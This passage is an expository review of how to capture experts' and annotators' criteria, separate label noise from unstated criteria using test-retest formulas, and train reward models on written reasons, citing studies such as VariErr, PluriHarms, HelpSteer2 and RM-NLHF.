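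Some professions have a less dependable vocabulary. Spangher and colleagues cite research in which mathematicians disagreed about what their own words for intuition meant, and studies in which scientific reviewers made an overall judgement first and then used explicit criteria to justify it. In such fields, experts may give similar-sounding rationales that mean different things.

### Experts, gatekeepers and crowds

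Spangher and colleagues assembled 42 prediction tasks that include judgements by very different people, which allows a comparison on a larger scale. They sorted the tasks into three kinds. In expert curation, editors or judges select a few winners from a pool, as with a prize. In gatekeeper verdicts, somebody accepts or rejects each item, as a journal or conference does. Community votes add up the reactions of many individuals, and the team includes citations of papers in this group.

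Written criteria did best at predicting experts' selections and worst at predicting community votes. In academia, they captured 64% of what the full model could predict about paper prizes, 61% for acceptances and 58% for citations. The contrast was much larger in fiction, where the criteria matched the full model on best-of lists but captured only 57% of what it could predict about story votes. Across 28 tasks, differences this large between the three kinds of outcome would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.011). The full model's advantage over written criteria, called the articulability gap, also tended to be larger when more people took part in each decision (correlation 0.46).

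The crowd in academia consists of experts, since the people who cite papers are researchers, like the people who review them and sit on prize committees. The fall from 64% to 58% therefore has to come mostly from something other than expertise, and it doesn't show that only experts can say what they want.

The number of judges might explain the gap. If half the readers of a forum vote for suspense and the other half for jokes, each reader could explain their vote perfectly, but a single list of criteria might still predict the total badly. Spangher and colleagues tested a related possibility by writing separate criteria for different subfields in eight tasks, and this did not close the gap. However, they divided the texts rather than the voters, so groups of readers with different tastes could still be part of the explanation.

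Prize juries and citations also select work in different ways. A jury meets, compares a limited set of candidates and may have to defend its choice, which favours reasons that can be stated. Citations build up over years and depend partly on who has already heard of the paper. In experiments on cultural markets that Spangher and colleagues cite, people judged the same works differently depending on what they could see of others' choices, an effect that no criterion about the text itself would capture.

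Their preferred explanation draws on the sociologist Harry Collins, who argued that groups hold some norms jointly and revise them too often for anyone to write them down. The correlation of 0.46 with the number of judges is consistent with this, but with 28 tasks its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.1 to 0.7. The true uncertainty is larger because several of the tasks share the same texts.

A project can isolate the effect of expertise by keeping everything else the same. The charity could have equal numbers of lawyers and tenants choose between the same pairs, answer the same question about each choice and write the same number of reasons. It would then draft one rubric from the lawyers' reasons and another from the tenants', and test how well each predicts new labels from the group whose reasons it was based on. The comparison should account for how much each group's members agree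 with each other, because a rubric can't reliably predict labels that the group disagrees on.

### Rubrics written by experts

Writing a rubric gives an expert more time to think than filling in a comment box beside each label, but the expert may still leave out what every colleague would take for granted. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) describes 103 questions with rubrics written by native speakers of Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic, recruited by the company Perle AI. The experts wrote down what a correct answer must contain before seeing any of the answers they would grade. Then, in a sensible response to criteria drift, they read each model's answer and added a penalty for every error they found.

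The guidelines required each criterion to contain all the information needed to apply it, so "mentions the capital of Canada" was unacceptable and "mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa" was fine. Five language models then applied the rubrics to the answers the experts had graded. The best, GPT-5.4, differed from the expert's score by about 10 percentage points on average, and the other four were systematically too lenient. All five did worse on cultural questions than on linguistic ones, and they had most trouble with criteria that required a native speaker's judgement and could not be checked by looking for particular words.

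As with the surgeons, the experts seem to have written criteria that only another insider could apply. The study can't confirm this because only one expert graded each answer. Agreement between experts therefore can't be measured, and a disagreement between the expert and the AI judge could come from an incomplete criterion, a weak judge or an unusual expert. Abdoli and colleagues acknowledge that the Egyptian and Iraqi graders differed in leniency, so they are cautious about comparing the models' scores on the two dialects.

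A project that commissions expert rubrics should therefore pay at least two more experts to apply them to the same answers. If the experts agree with one another but not with an AI judge or a lay annotator, they probably share knowledge that the rubric leaves out. If they disagree among themselves, adding criteria may not help. Spangher and colleagues report that peer review, but not more rules, reduced disagreement among the food-safety inspectors who had applied the same written code inconsistently.

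### How to interview an expert

The structured interviews in the surgical studies are a form of cognitive task analysis, which aims to recover the judgements behind skilled work. *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques* lists the main methods: watching people work, having them think aloud, asking probe questions with something to remind them of the case, and going back over critical incidents. All of these methods focus on a particular case. A question about one passage in one answer gives an expert something specific to remember, while a general question such as "What makes a good answer?" invites them to recite the textbook.

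The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, from surgical societies in Europe and the United States, gives a fairly complete list of interview questions. The interviewer takes the procedure one step at a time and asks for missing information, examples of doing the step well and badly, errors the expert has made or seen, and the skills required. The interviewer also asks which step is most critical and which parts are most challenging. *How well do software assistants for minimally invasive partial nephrectomy*, a study of keyhole kidney surgery, likewise asked surgeons what was difficult about each step and which cues and strategies they used to deal with it.

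These questions are easy to adapt. With a labelled pair on the screen, an interviewer could ask a housing lawyer:

- Which sentence settled it, and what did it tell you?
- What would a new volunteer at the charity miss here?
- Have you seen an answer that looked like this one and was wrong?
- What is the smallest change that would make you prefer the other answer?

The last question is the most useful, because the project team can make the change and show the lawyer the edited pair a week later. If the lawyer's preference stays the same, the stated reason was at best incomplete.

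A recording may help experts who struggle to reconstruct how they made a decision. Blackhall and colleagues describe a method in which experts wear a head-mounted camera while they work, then talk through the footage with an interviewer. Seeing the task again from their own viewpoint helps them recall what they were thinking, and talking afterwards avoids distracting them while they work. For an annotator, a screen recording would serve the same purpose.

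Interviews are expensive. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues give a figure of 30 to 35 hours of work by trained analysts for each hour of expertise they capture, and estimate that their own study took about 30 hours. The number of experts matters too. In the cricothyrotomy study, an expert with prompting described 66% of the steps. If experts forgot steps independently of one another, $n$ of them would between them describe a share of

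$$1 - (1 - 0.66)^n,$$

which is 88% for two experts and 96% for three. Real experts trained in the same way will tend to forget the same things, so these figures are optimistic, and a step that every expert forgot would not be on the list at all. Even so, most of the benefit should come from the first few people. The surgical societies usually involve more than 15 experts over three to six months, but they are building formal tests of competence. Larger numbers also bring problems of their own. Militello, Salwei and colleagues, in *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, interviewed 102 anaesthesiologists and found it a challenge to keep the technique consistent across a large team of interviewers.

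A persistent interviewer can also draw out reasons that the expert makes up on the spot, as happened to the boy at the wheel of fortune. Counting extra steps does not rule this out. If other surgeons endorse a step, it is probably good advice, but the surgeon who mentioned it may never have been following it. A better check, taken from the chick study, is to give the result to people who lack the skill and see whether they can use it. The method does well on this measure. *Cognitive task analysis for expert-based instruction in healthcare* (Clark, 2014) reports that teaching based on these interviews increased learning by an average of 45% over teaching based on other forms of task analysis. Clark advocates the method, so the size of the benefit deserves some caution.

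### Matching raters to the task

For the charity, the choice depends on what each label is about. Lawyers are the right raters for whether an answer states the law correctly. Their reasons should be fairly trustworthy when the label depends on a rule they learned in words, such as a notice period, but less reliable when they explain why one correct answer seemed more sensible than another. Tenants are better placed to judge whether a worried tenant could follow the answer and act on it. Lawyers may explain their views on clarity more fluently, but the charity needs the tenants' views. Tenants can label many of these pairs and afterwards give a short reason for each label in a sample.

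Lay raters can make some of the judgements about accuracy if the charity can get the lawyers' criteria into words that other people can apply. Suppose it interviews three lawyers and analyses about an hour of decisions from each. Each hour of decisions takes 30 to 35 hours to analyse, so the total is about 100 hours, compared with 600 for the main labelling. The analyst turns the interviews into a page of rules and a small collection of difficult cases, which the lawyers then correct.

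Two lawyers then label 200 new pairs for accuracy. Ordinary annotators label a random half of these pairs before reading the page and the other half afterwards. Suppose the lawyers agree with each other on 85% of pairs. If the annotators' agreement with them rises from 60% to 80%, the annotators can take over most of the labelling, leaving the lawyers the cases the page does not cover. If it rises only to 65%, the charity should interview the lawyers again about the pairs the annotators still get wrong. The lawyers should label accuracy themselves until a revised page leads to better agreement on new pairs.

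## Separating unstated criteria from label noise

Two lawyers with the same idea of an accurate answer will still disagree on some pairs, because each of them sometimes misreads an answer, clicks the wrong button or decides a close call differently on another day. Label noise is this kind of variation, which reflects no difference in the items or in the criteria applied. It is easy to mistake for an inability to state one's criteria. Suppose an annotator says that she prefers the more accurate answer, but this rule predicts only 75% of her labels. She may have left out part of her criterion, or she may have stated it perfectly but applied it unevenly, in which case no stated rule could predict the labels that she would not repeat.

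### Correcting for labels that would not repeat

To tell these explanations apart, a project needs her test-retest agreement, which is how often she gives the same label when she sees the same item again. Suppose she has an underlying criterion that favours one response in every pair, and each label departs from it with probability $e$, independently of the others. Two labels for the same pair agree if both follow the criterion or both depart from it, so the test-retest agreement is

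$$a = (1-e)^2 + e^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}.$$

If an annotator repeats 80% of her labels when she labels the same items again, her error rate $e$ is about 0.113. Even a perfect statement of her criterion would then predict only 88.7% of her labels.

A stated rule can predict a label in two ways. It can match the criterion when the label does too, or it can miss the criterion when the label also misses it. If the rule matches the criterion on a share $m$ of pairs, it predicts a share $p = m(1-e) + (1-m)e$ of the labels. Rearranging gives

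$$m = \frac{p - e}{1 - 2e}.$$

If a rule predicts 75% of the labels, $m$ is about 82%, so the rule misses about 18% of her criterion rather than 25%.

| Labels repeated | Chance that a label departs from the criterion | Most that any stated rule can predict | Match with the criterion if the rule predicts 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.6% | 97.4% | 76% |
| 90% | 5.3% | 94.7% | 78% |
| 80% | 11.3% | 88.7% | 82% |
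| 70% | 18.4% | 81.6% | 90% |
| 62.5% | 25% | 75% | 100% |

In the bottom row, the annotator has described her criterion completely, and better wording would gain nothing.

The correction matters less when a project compares two predictors of the same labels. In the housing charity's test, the rubric matched 70% of the annotators' choices and the reward model matched 74%. Correcting for 80% test-retest agreement raises these figures to 76% and 81%, but the rubric's advantage over guessing is still 83% of the reward model's, because noise reduces both advantages by the same proportion.

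### Where the correction goes wrong

An annotator who remembers a pair may repeat her first label, which makes her look more reliable than she is. A habit of choosing the left-hand answer has the same effect if the pair appears in the same order both times. Reversing the order in half the repeats exposes this habit, because someone who always chose the left-hand answer would contradict herself on every reversed pair.

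The formula also assumes that she errs equally often on every pair. Suppose she never errs on half the pairs, which are clear, and repeats only 60% of her labels on the other half, which are close. Her overall agreement is still 80%, but her labels now differ from her criterion 13.8% of the time, so no rule can predict more than 86.2% of them. If her stated rule predicts 75% of all her labels, including every label on the clear pairs, it predicts only half of those on the close pairs, which is no better than guessing. The rule then matches her criterion on 75% of pairs, not the 82% the formula gives. A project should therefore calculate the correction separately for clear and close pairs, for example by using annotators' confidence ratings to sort them.

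Small samples are another problem. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between, giving each person 15 to 20 repeats. At 50 cents a label, 5% repetition adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Fifteen to 20 repeats are enough to find someone who answers at random, but not to correct an individual's score. If an annotator repeats 16 of 20 labels, the 95% confidence interval for her true rate runs from 58% to 92%, and the corrected match for the 75% rule could be anything from 77% to 100%. Pooling 500 repeats across annotators narrows the range for the corrected match to between 81% and 84%, but only for the group as a whole.

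Finally, the annotator must have a criterion, and it must stay the same between the two labels.

### From no attitude to a stable preference

Ghafouri and colleagues classify annotators' responses by how much they reveal about the annotator's values. Non-attitudes reveal nothing, and preferences constructed on the spot reveal a little. Genuine preferences reveal the most, although some are not yet settled. A fourth category, measurement artefacts, covers responses that reflect a fault in the task, such as a confusing scale.

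One proposal includes four consistency tests. A temporal test repeats an item later, a framing test rewords it without changing its meaning, and an order test reverses the two responses. A cross-item test checks whether an annotator takes a coherent position across items that involve the same value. None of these tests would reveal that annotators interpret "helpful" differently from one another.

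To try out the temporal test, the team searched PRISM for participants who had rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The team classified 44 cases in which the ratings differed by at least 15 points, labelling 57% non-attitudes, 32% constructed preferences, 9% artefacts and the one remaining case a genuine but unsettled preference. Because these cases include only inconsistent ratings, the percentages do not show how common non-attitudes are overall. The classification also depends on the researchers' view that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. But PRISM participants often rated several answers side by side, so a plain greeting may have scored lower next to a warmer one.

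The team's broader estimate for PRISM is less convincing. They counted 136 inconsistencies among 683 pairs of ratings of similar prompts, but only 65 of the 136 involved identical responses. In the other 71, people gave different scores to different responses, which is not inconsistent.

The evidence on framing comes from PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. On three pairs of prompts that a researcher judged equivalent, 71% of the paired ratings differed by no more than 15 points on a 100-point scale, and 17% differed by more than 30. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other. This evidence is limited because it covers only three pairs and relies on one researcher's judgment that they were equivalent.

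The finding that removing inconsistent annotators flipped 18.6% of majority verdicts also comes from PluriHarms, which measured consistency within themes, such as self-harm or privacy, rather than by repeating items. For each annotator, it divided the variation in ratings within a theme by the variation in random sets of the same annotator's ratings. Annotators with a ratio below the median, the more consistent half, rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the others did. In simulations with five annotators per prompt, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11.

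This is good evidence that the choice of annotators affects the verdict, but weaker evidence that the flipped verdicts had been noise. A theme contains both mild and severe prompts, so an annotator who distinguishes them can have a higher ratio than one who condemns them all. The simulation also lacked a comparison with a random half of the annotators, which would have flipped some close verdicts too. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether removing inconsistent annotators improves a reward model. Before a project removes anyone, it should check whether this makes the labels stricter or more lenient overall. Screening applicants would not avoid the problem, because demographic, political and psychological measures barely predicted who would be inconsistent.

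### Changed minds and noisy answers

An annotator may also give a different label because her criterion has changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* examines this by asking participants which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. They made 60 such choices in each of up to five sessions, based on eight features such as years on the waiting list and number of dependants. Six choices appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order each time. The analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three sessions.

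Depending on the choice, 6% to 20% of answers differed from the person's usual one. These figures correspond to $e$ in the formulas above, so two answers from the same person to the same question would agree about 89% of the time for the most consistent choice and 68% for the least. People were less consistent when the features favored different answers and when they considered more features.

Noise and change should leave different traces. Noise should be about the same whether the two answers are an hour or two weeks apart, whereas a changing criterion should produce more disagreement as time passes. If $a_1$ is the agreement within a session and $a_2$ the agreement between sessions, the share of items on which the criterion has changed is

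$$d = \frac{a_1 - a_2}{2a_1 - 1}.$$

With 85% agreement within sessions and 78% between them, the criterion has changed on 10% of items. The study instead fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. The models agreed less the further apart the sessions were, but the correlation was only −0.12, so most of the instability was not a steady change over time.

The most consistent participants increasingly relied on the one feature that mattered most to them. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what they cared about. A project would want to ignore changes caused by fatigue and learn from the others, but the choices look the same in both cases. The study concludes that researchers need people's reasons as well as their choices.

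An annotator can give the same labels on every retest and still misdescribe her reasons for them. When people scored how important each feature was to their choices, the gap between those scores and the importance inferred from their choices was largest among the most consistent people, who also relied on few features. If noise were the main cause of the gap, it should have been largest among the least consistent people. But the difference was only borderline significant, and rankings and written descriptions showed no clear difference between groups.

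### Using reasons to find errors

When two annotators disagree, their reasons can help show whether one of them made a mistake. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested this on natural language inference, a task in which people read a short passage and decide whether a statement about it is true, false or undetermined. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a sentence to explain each label, producing 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, they saw all the explanations for each item, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each one made sense for its label.

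In a study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, annotators upheld 88.6% of their own explanations for their labels, and a majority of the other annotators upheld 82.8%. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if no annotator who gave it upheld their own explanation for it. About 15% of labels were errors (129 of 878, counting each label once per item). With these removed, items still had an average of 1.5 labels, so much of the disagreement was legitimate.

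In one item, the passage says that a newspaper preprint might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and annotators had to judge the statement that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator called the statement false because the passage gives the price in cents. Others pointed out that the passage mentions only the lowest price, which leaves the statement undetermined. The first annotator later rejected their own explanation, although two colleagues accepted it. It is hard to say whether this annotator had made a mistake or was persuaded by the other explanations.

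The method is stricter than asking annotators whether they stand by a label, but more lenient than having them label the item again. People may accept a sensible explanation without being able to reproduce the judgement behind it, so 88.6% is probably higher than test-retest agreement would have been. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the same data to estimate how difficult each item is and how annotators differ. The second round took each annotator about 15 hours, or 28 seconds per explanation, so the method is practical for a sample of disputed items.

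Researchers found far fewer errors when they counted only obvious misreadings. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, collected 1,415 explanations for 122 items. The explanations in only six responses, on three items, showed that the annotator had misread the text. Removing annotators who failed control questions, the usual way to reduce noise, did not work on these data.

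Most of the other disagreements had understandable causes. One passage says that most pundits side with the commentator George Stephanopoulos on air strikes, and annotators had to judge the statement that this view has won him a very large following among pundits. One annotator called the statement true because most pundits must be a large number. Another called it undetermined because there might be only three pundits. A third questioned whether the air strikes were the reason for his following. Each annotator could have given the same label every time and accurately explained why.

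Annotators' reasons can also reveal different criteria behind matching labels. On about 13% of the items, annotators chose the same label for very different reasons. Two people who both prefer a longer answer, one for its facts and the other for its friendly tone, may choose differently on the next pair. Agreement on labels is not enough to show that annotators share a criterion.

### Disagreement in preference data

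Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied why annotators disagree about chatbot answers. After excluding disagreements in which every annotator had at most a slight preference, they found conflicting preferences on 39% of the answer pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of these pairs and assigned each pair one or more causes from a list of ten.

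| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The researchers attribute over 75% of the disagreements to causes such as style or an unclear request, and conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences and not noise. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion, because they inferred the causes from the responses and not from the annotators' reasons. If one answer has 356 words and the other 53, a disagreement could easily be attributed to length even if one annotator had misread an answer. Many pairs on which annotators agree probably differ in length too. The study also didn't have annotators label the same pairs twice, which would have shown how many of the disagreements recur.

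If annotators labeled some pairs twice, a project could apply the formula for changed criteria to two different people. Suppose annotators repeat 80% of their own labels but agree with one another on only 68% of pairs. If they shared a criterion and made errors independently, they would also agree on 80% of pairs. The formula gives $0.12/0.6 = 0.2$, so their criteria differ on about 20% of pairs. Reading their reasons for the disputed pairs can then show how the criteria differ.

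Repeat labels should use the same format as the original task. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 students both score individual chatbot answers and choose between the same answers in pairs, whereas Bansal and colleagues had used different people for each format. The choice implied by a student's scores matched that student's direct choice 60% of the time, counting ties as a separate answer. Two different students who compared the same pair agreed 59% of the time. Most of the mismatches involved a tie, and reversals made up 12% of cases. Nobody repeated a format, so the study can't show how much of the inconsistency was ordinary noise. But a project that checked its pairwise labels against individual scores would probably underestimate how consistent its annotators were.

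### Recognisable reasons and sound labels

Annotators explain their labels in consistent ways across different items. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which of the four VariErr annotators had written an explanation. They converted each label and explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then removed the part that reflected the item. A simple classifier identified the author of a single explanation 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Given the average of 50 explanations by the same person, it was right 96% of the time.

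Some of the habits were stylistic. One annotator wrote the longest explanations, and another used "I" and words such as "might" most often. The annotators also differed in how often they chose each label. To check whether these patterns were due to chance, Chen and colleagues randomly reassigned the explanations for each item among the four annotators 5,000 times. The real differences in style were much larger than those in the reassigned data.

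Annotators can explain their labels in a consistent way without applying a consistent criterion. Someone who chose at random but always wrote two careful sentences about accuracy would be easy to recognise from those explanations. Such habits are more useful for noticing a change. If an annotator's last 50 reasons no longer resemble the earlier ones, the annotator may have adopted new criteria, started using a chatbot or let someone else use the account.

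A fluent reason also doesn't prove that a label is sound. The swap test shows that people can rationalise a choice within seconds, so an explanation given during labelling can still be a rationalisation, although *From Ground Truth to Measurement* describes the VariErr explanations as capturing reasoning at the time of labelling rather than later rationalisation. Noisy labels can also come with reasons as good as those for sound labels. One PRISM participant scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. A participant could have defended the high score by calling the answer balanced and the low one by calling it evasive.

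A project should therefore collect a new label and a new reason for some repeated items, without showing the annotator their earlier answers. If the label changes and both reasons are plausible, the pair is probably a close call, and the reasons show which considerations compete. If the label stays the same but the reason changes, the annotator may have several reasons or may not know which one decided the choice. Only the first case is label noise, but a single rationale would have been misleading in both.

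### What noisy labels do to a reward model

Wu tested how much label noise a reward model can tolerate by randomly swapping the chosen and rejected responses in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of 160,800 training pairs from HH-RLHF. Wu trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the corrupted data and tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels. The main measure was the reward margin, the average difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. The margin fell by half when about 16% of the labels were corrupted for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

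Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen response scores higher, barely changed at first. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. The Bradley-Terry model explains why. Suppose annotators prefer response A to response B 90% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 2.2. If a project swaps a share $s$ of the labels, A will win in a share

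$$0.9(1-s) + 0.1s$$

of them. With 20% swapped, this is 74%, and the score difference falls to 1.05, less than half its original size. But A still scores higher, so the pair still counts as correct. Random swaps pull every preference towards 50% without reversing it until half the labels are wrong. Accuracy falls slightly sooner in practice, because a small difference is easier for the model's other errors to overturn.

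The loss of margin makes reward models worse at picking answers. Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, used each reward model to pick the best answer, and scored the picks with a model trained on the original labels. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less the selection improved the answers, and with half of them swapped it was no better than picking at random. The scores that the models trained on swapped labels gave their own picks still rose as they had more answers to choose from.

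Noise also made the smaller model rely more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped. Even with half the labels swapped, which left no information about preferences in the training data, the model tended to rank longer answers higher. Researchers who find that their reward model favours long answers might conclude that annotators have an unstated preference for length, when part of the cause is label noise.

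The percentages needed to halve the margin are in addition to the noise already in HH-RLHF. Wu estimates that noise at 10% to 15% because researchers and annotators agreed on only about 63% of pairs. If the two groups had shared a criterion and erred equally often, the correction above would give a noise rate of about 25%. The rate would be lower if they applied different criteria. Both of Wu's models are also small by current standards, and larger ones may tolerate more noise.

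Real annotators are least consistent on close calls, so their mistakes are not random. Wu therefore also swapped 30% of the labels selectively. Swapping labels on the pairs with the largest margins left most of the signal intact, while swapping them on the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it. The model trained with swapped labels on close pairs reversed 40% of the preferences of the model trained on the original labels, compared with 23% when the swaps were on clear pairs. Wu's explanation is that close pairs contribute disproportionately to what a reward model learns. Once a model scores a clear pair correctly, a correct label for that pair has little further effect on training, while labels for close pairs continue to affect it.

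That cannot be the whole explanation, because a wrong label on a clear pair produces an especially large update in the wrong direction. In a simple linear model, swapping the labels on the clearest pairs would do more damage, since those pairs provide the strongest evidence of what people prefer. The model may be able to learn the obvious distinctions from many other pairs but the subtle ones from only a few, though Wu did not test this. A project can test it on its own data by having annotators relabel several hundred close pairs and several hundred clear ones, then correcting each set in turn and retraining the reward model. If correcting the close pairs improves the model more, the project should spend most of its budget for repeat labels on them.

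## Training reward models on written reasons

A label shows a reward model only which response won. A written reason can also point to the relevant detail, such as a deadline that only one of two answers mentions. This extra information could plausibly make up for noisy or scarce labels. Developers use reasons in training in three ways. They can train the model to write a reason before its verdict, train it to write reasons as a side task while it learns to score responses, or have it write its own critique and reward it when the critique agrees with a reason someone else wrote.

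### Writing a reason before the verdict

A generative reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and two responses, compares them in words and then names the better one. To train it on annotators' reasons, developers join each reason and verdict into a single text and adjust the model to make that text more probable. If $z_t$ is the $t$-th token of the text (a word or part of a word), the loss is

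$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(z_t \mid x, y_1, y_2, z_{<t}),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the prompt $x$, the responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and all the earlier tokens.

In 2024, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on the HelpSteer2 justifications and compared them with models trained only on the preferences. They started every model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and used about 6,800 pairs for training. They tested the models on RewardBench, where a reward model has to pick the better response in 2,985 comparisons.

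| What the model learned to produce | RewardBench overall | Difficult chat | Maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full justification, then a verdict sentence | 88.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
| Verdict sentence only | 88.4 | 78.7 | 85.3 |
| Label only | 90.0 | 80.0 | 90.9 |
| Bradley-Terry score, simplest version | 91.5 | 80.3 | 97.9 |
| Bradley-Terry score, best version | 94.1 | 85.7 | 98.1 |

The better Bradley-Terry models also used the strength of each preference or started from a model trained on helpfulness ratings. The simplest one used the same information as the label-only model, so it is the fairest comparison.

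A model trained to write full justifications scored 1.9 points lower than one trained on labels alone, but most of that difference was present without the reasons. A model that learned to produce only a set sentence, such as "Response 1 is better than Response 2", scored 1.6 points below the label-only model. Adding the reasons lowered the score by another 0.3 points, which is too little to mean much. It raised the score by 3.5 points on difficult chat, the category that the HelpSteer2 team considered closest to its training data, and lowered the scores for easier chat and safety by 2 to 2.5 points.

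The generative format probably explains some of the gap. The HelpSteer2 team suspected that judging two responses in one text is harder than scoring each separately, and even the label-only model scored 1.5 points below the simplest Bradley-Terry model. Incomplete reasons may also have contributed. The model scored 86.1 with one justification per pair and 88.1 with up to three, mostly because it did much better on difficult chat. Three people will usually name more considerations than one. They also write in more varied styles, so variety of style is unlikely to have been the main problem. However, the extra justifications also gave the model more text to learn from, which may explain some of the improvement.

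Another explanation is that the loss counts every token equally. A HelpSteer2 justification runs to roughly a hundred tokens, and only a few tokens in the verdict indicate which response won, so the model can reduce the loss mostly by learning to write like an annotator. Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, studied this problem with reasons that a commercial model had written for Chinese language tasks. Their smallest model averaged 73.4% when it learned labels alone and 68.1% when it learned each label followed by a reason. It reached 77.0% with the same reasons when they gave the label more weight by averaging the loss over the label tokens and the reason tokens separately and then adding the two averages.

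The effect of written reasons also depends on the task. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (*Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, 2025) had GPT-3.5 write reasons for 18 tasks, kept the ones that led to the right answer, and trained a small model to write a reason before its answer. Accuracy rose by more than 40 points on all four mathematics datasets but fell on 11 of the 18 tasks. The HelpSteer2 reasons brought no such gain on maths and code, probably because GPT-3.5's reasons were worked solutions, while an annotator who writes that some code is correct has usually left out the checks that showed it.

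### Adding a second loss for reasons

Developers can protect the label by leaving the preference loss in place and adding a separate loss for reasons. Yang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Reward Modeling*, did this for a model that judges edited images. Most of the network is shared, but one output gives a score and another writes an explanation. The total loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{rank}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{text}},$$

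where $L_{\text{rank}}$ is a preference loss like the Bradley-Terry one and $\alpha$, set to 0.7, is the weight on the explanations. After training, the team stops using the part that writes, so the finished reward model costs no more to run than an ordinary one. Accuracy on a test of image edits rose from 79.2% with the ranking loss alone to 85.1%. GPT-5 wrote all 200,000 explanations.

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, had earlier added reasons to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their loss is

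$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \gamma \log \pi(r \mid x, y_w \succ y_l),$$

where $r$ is the reason, $y_w$ the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one and $\gamma$ the weight on the reasons. The second term is small when the chatbot finds the given reason a likely explanation of the preference. Small open models wrote the reasons, and in the main experiments the writer was the same 7-billion-parameter model that the team then trained.

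On one dataset, ordinary DPO needed about 9,000 pairs before the chatbot won 60% of comparisons with its starting point, as judged by GPT-4o. Training with reasons needed about 3,000, and the chatbot eventually won more than 66%. Its answers were less than a fifth as long as those from ordinary DPO. Just and colleagues noticed that answers became much shorter when the reasons mentioned conciseness. Shorter answers may be welcome, but this also means that whoever writes the reasons can add a criterion. If a language model writes reasons that cite brevity for answers that annotators chose for their accuracy, the chatbot may learn to be brief.

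A second loss can also help whatever its content, by discouraging the model from fitting the preferences too closely. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) controls for this by also testing ordinary regularisation, a general penalty against overfitting. People compared the behaviour of systems trained with different rewards, without knowing which was which. In one setting, adding reasons to the preference loss raised the system's score from 33% to 65%, but adding regularisation instead raised it to 68%, about the same as the full method with both (67%). In the other setting, regularisation without reasons reached 82% and reasons without regularisation 67%. If the only baseline had been unregularised, the improvement would have been attributed to the reasons, even though regularisation could produce it without them.

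### Scoring a model's critique against a reason

Newer methods have the model write its own critique. For each pair, it produces several critiques with verdicts, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. If the reward depends only on the verdict, a guess earns the full reward half the time, and training reinforces whatever critique came with it. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, as did 44% of those from a specialised 7-billion-parameter reward model.

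Their method, RM-NLHF, compares each critique with one that a person wrote for HelpSteer3. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid,} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong,} \\ 1 + \lambda q & \text{if the verdict is right,} \end{cases}$$

where $q$ is 1 if the two critiques agree well enough and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the value of agreement. A language model extracts the core arguments from both critiques and calculates F1, a score that is high only if the critique covers most of the person's arguments and adds few others. The threshold is 0.5. A critique attached to a wrong verdict gets nothing, however good it is. When the RM-NLHF team dropped this rule, accuracy fell.

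Most preference data has no human critiques, so the team trained a second model to predict the reward for pairs without them, and kept updating it as the first model's critiques changed. Rewarding critiques only on pairs that had a human critique worked worse than ignoring critiques altogether. The team attributes this to conflicting signals, because the same verdict then received a higher reward on some pairs than on others.

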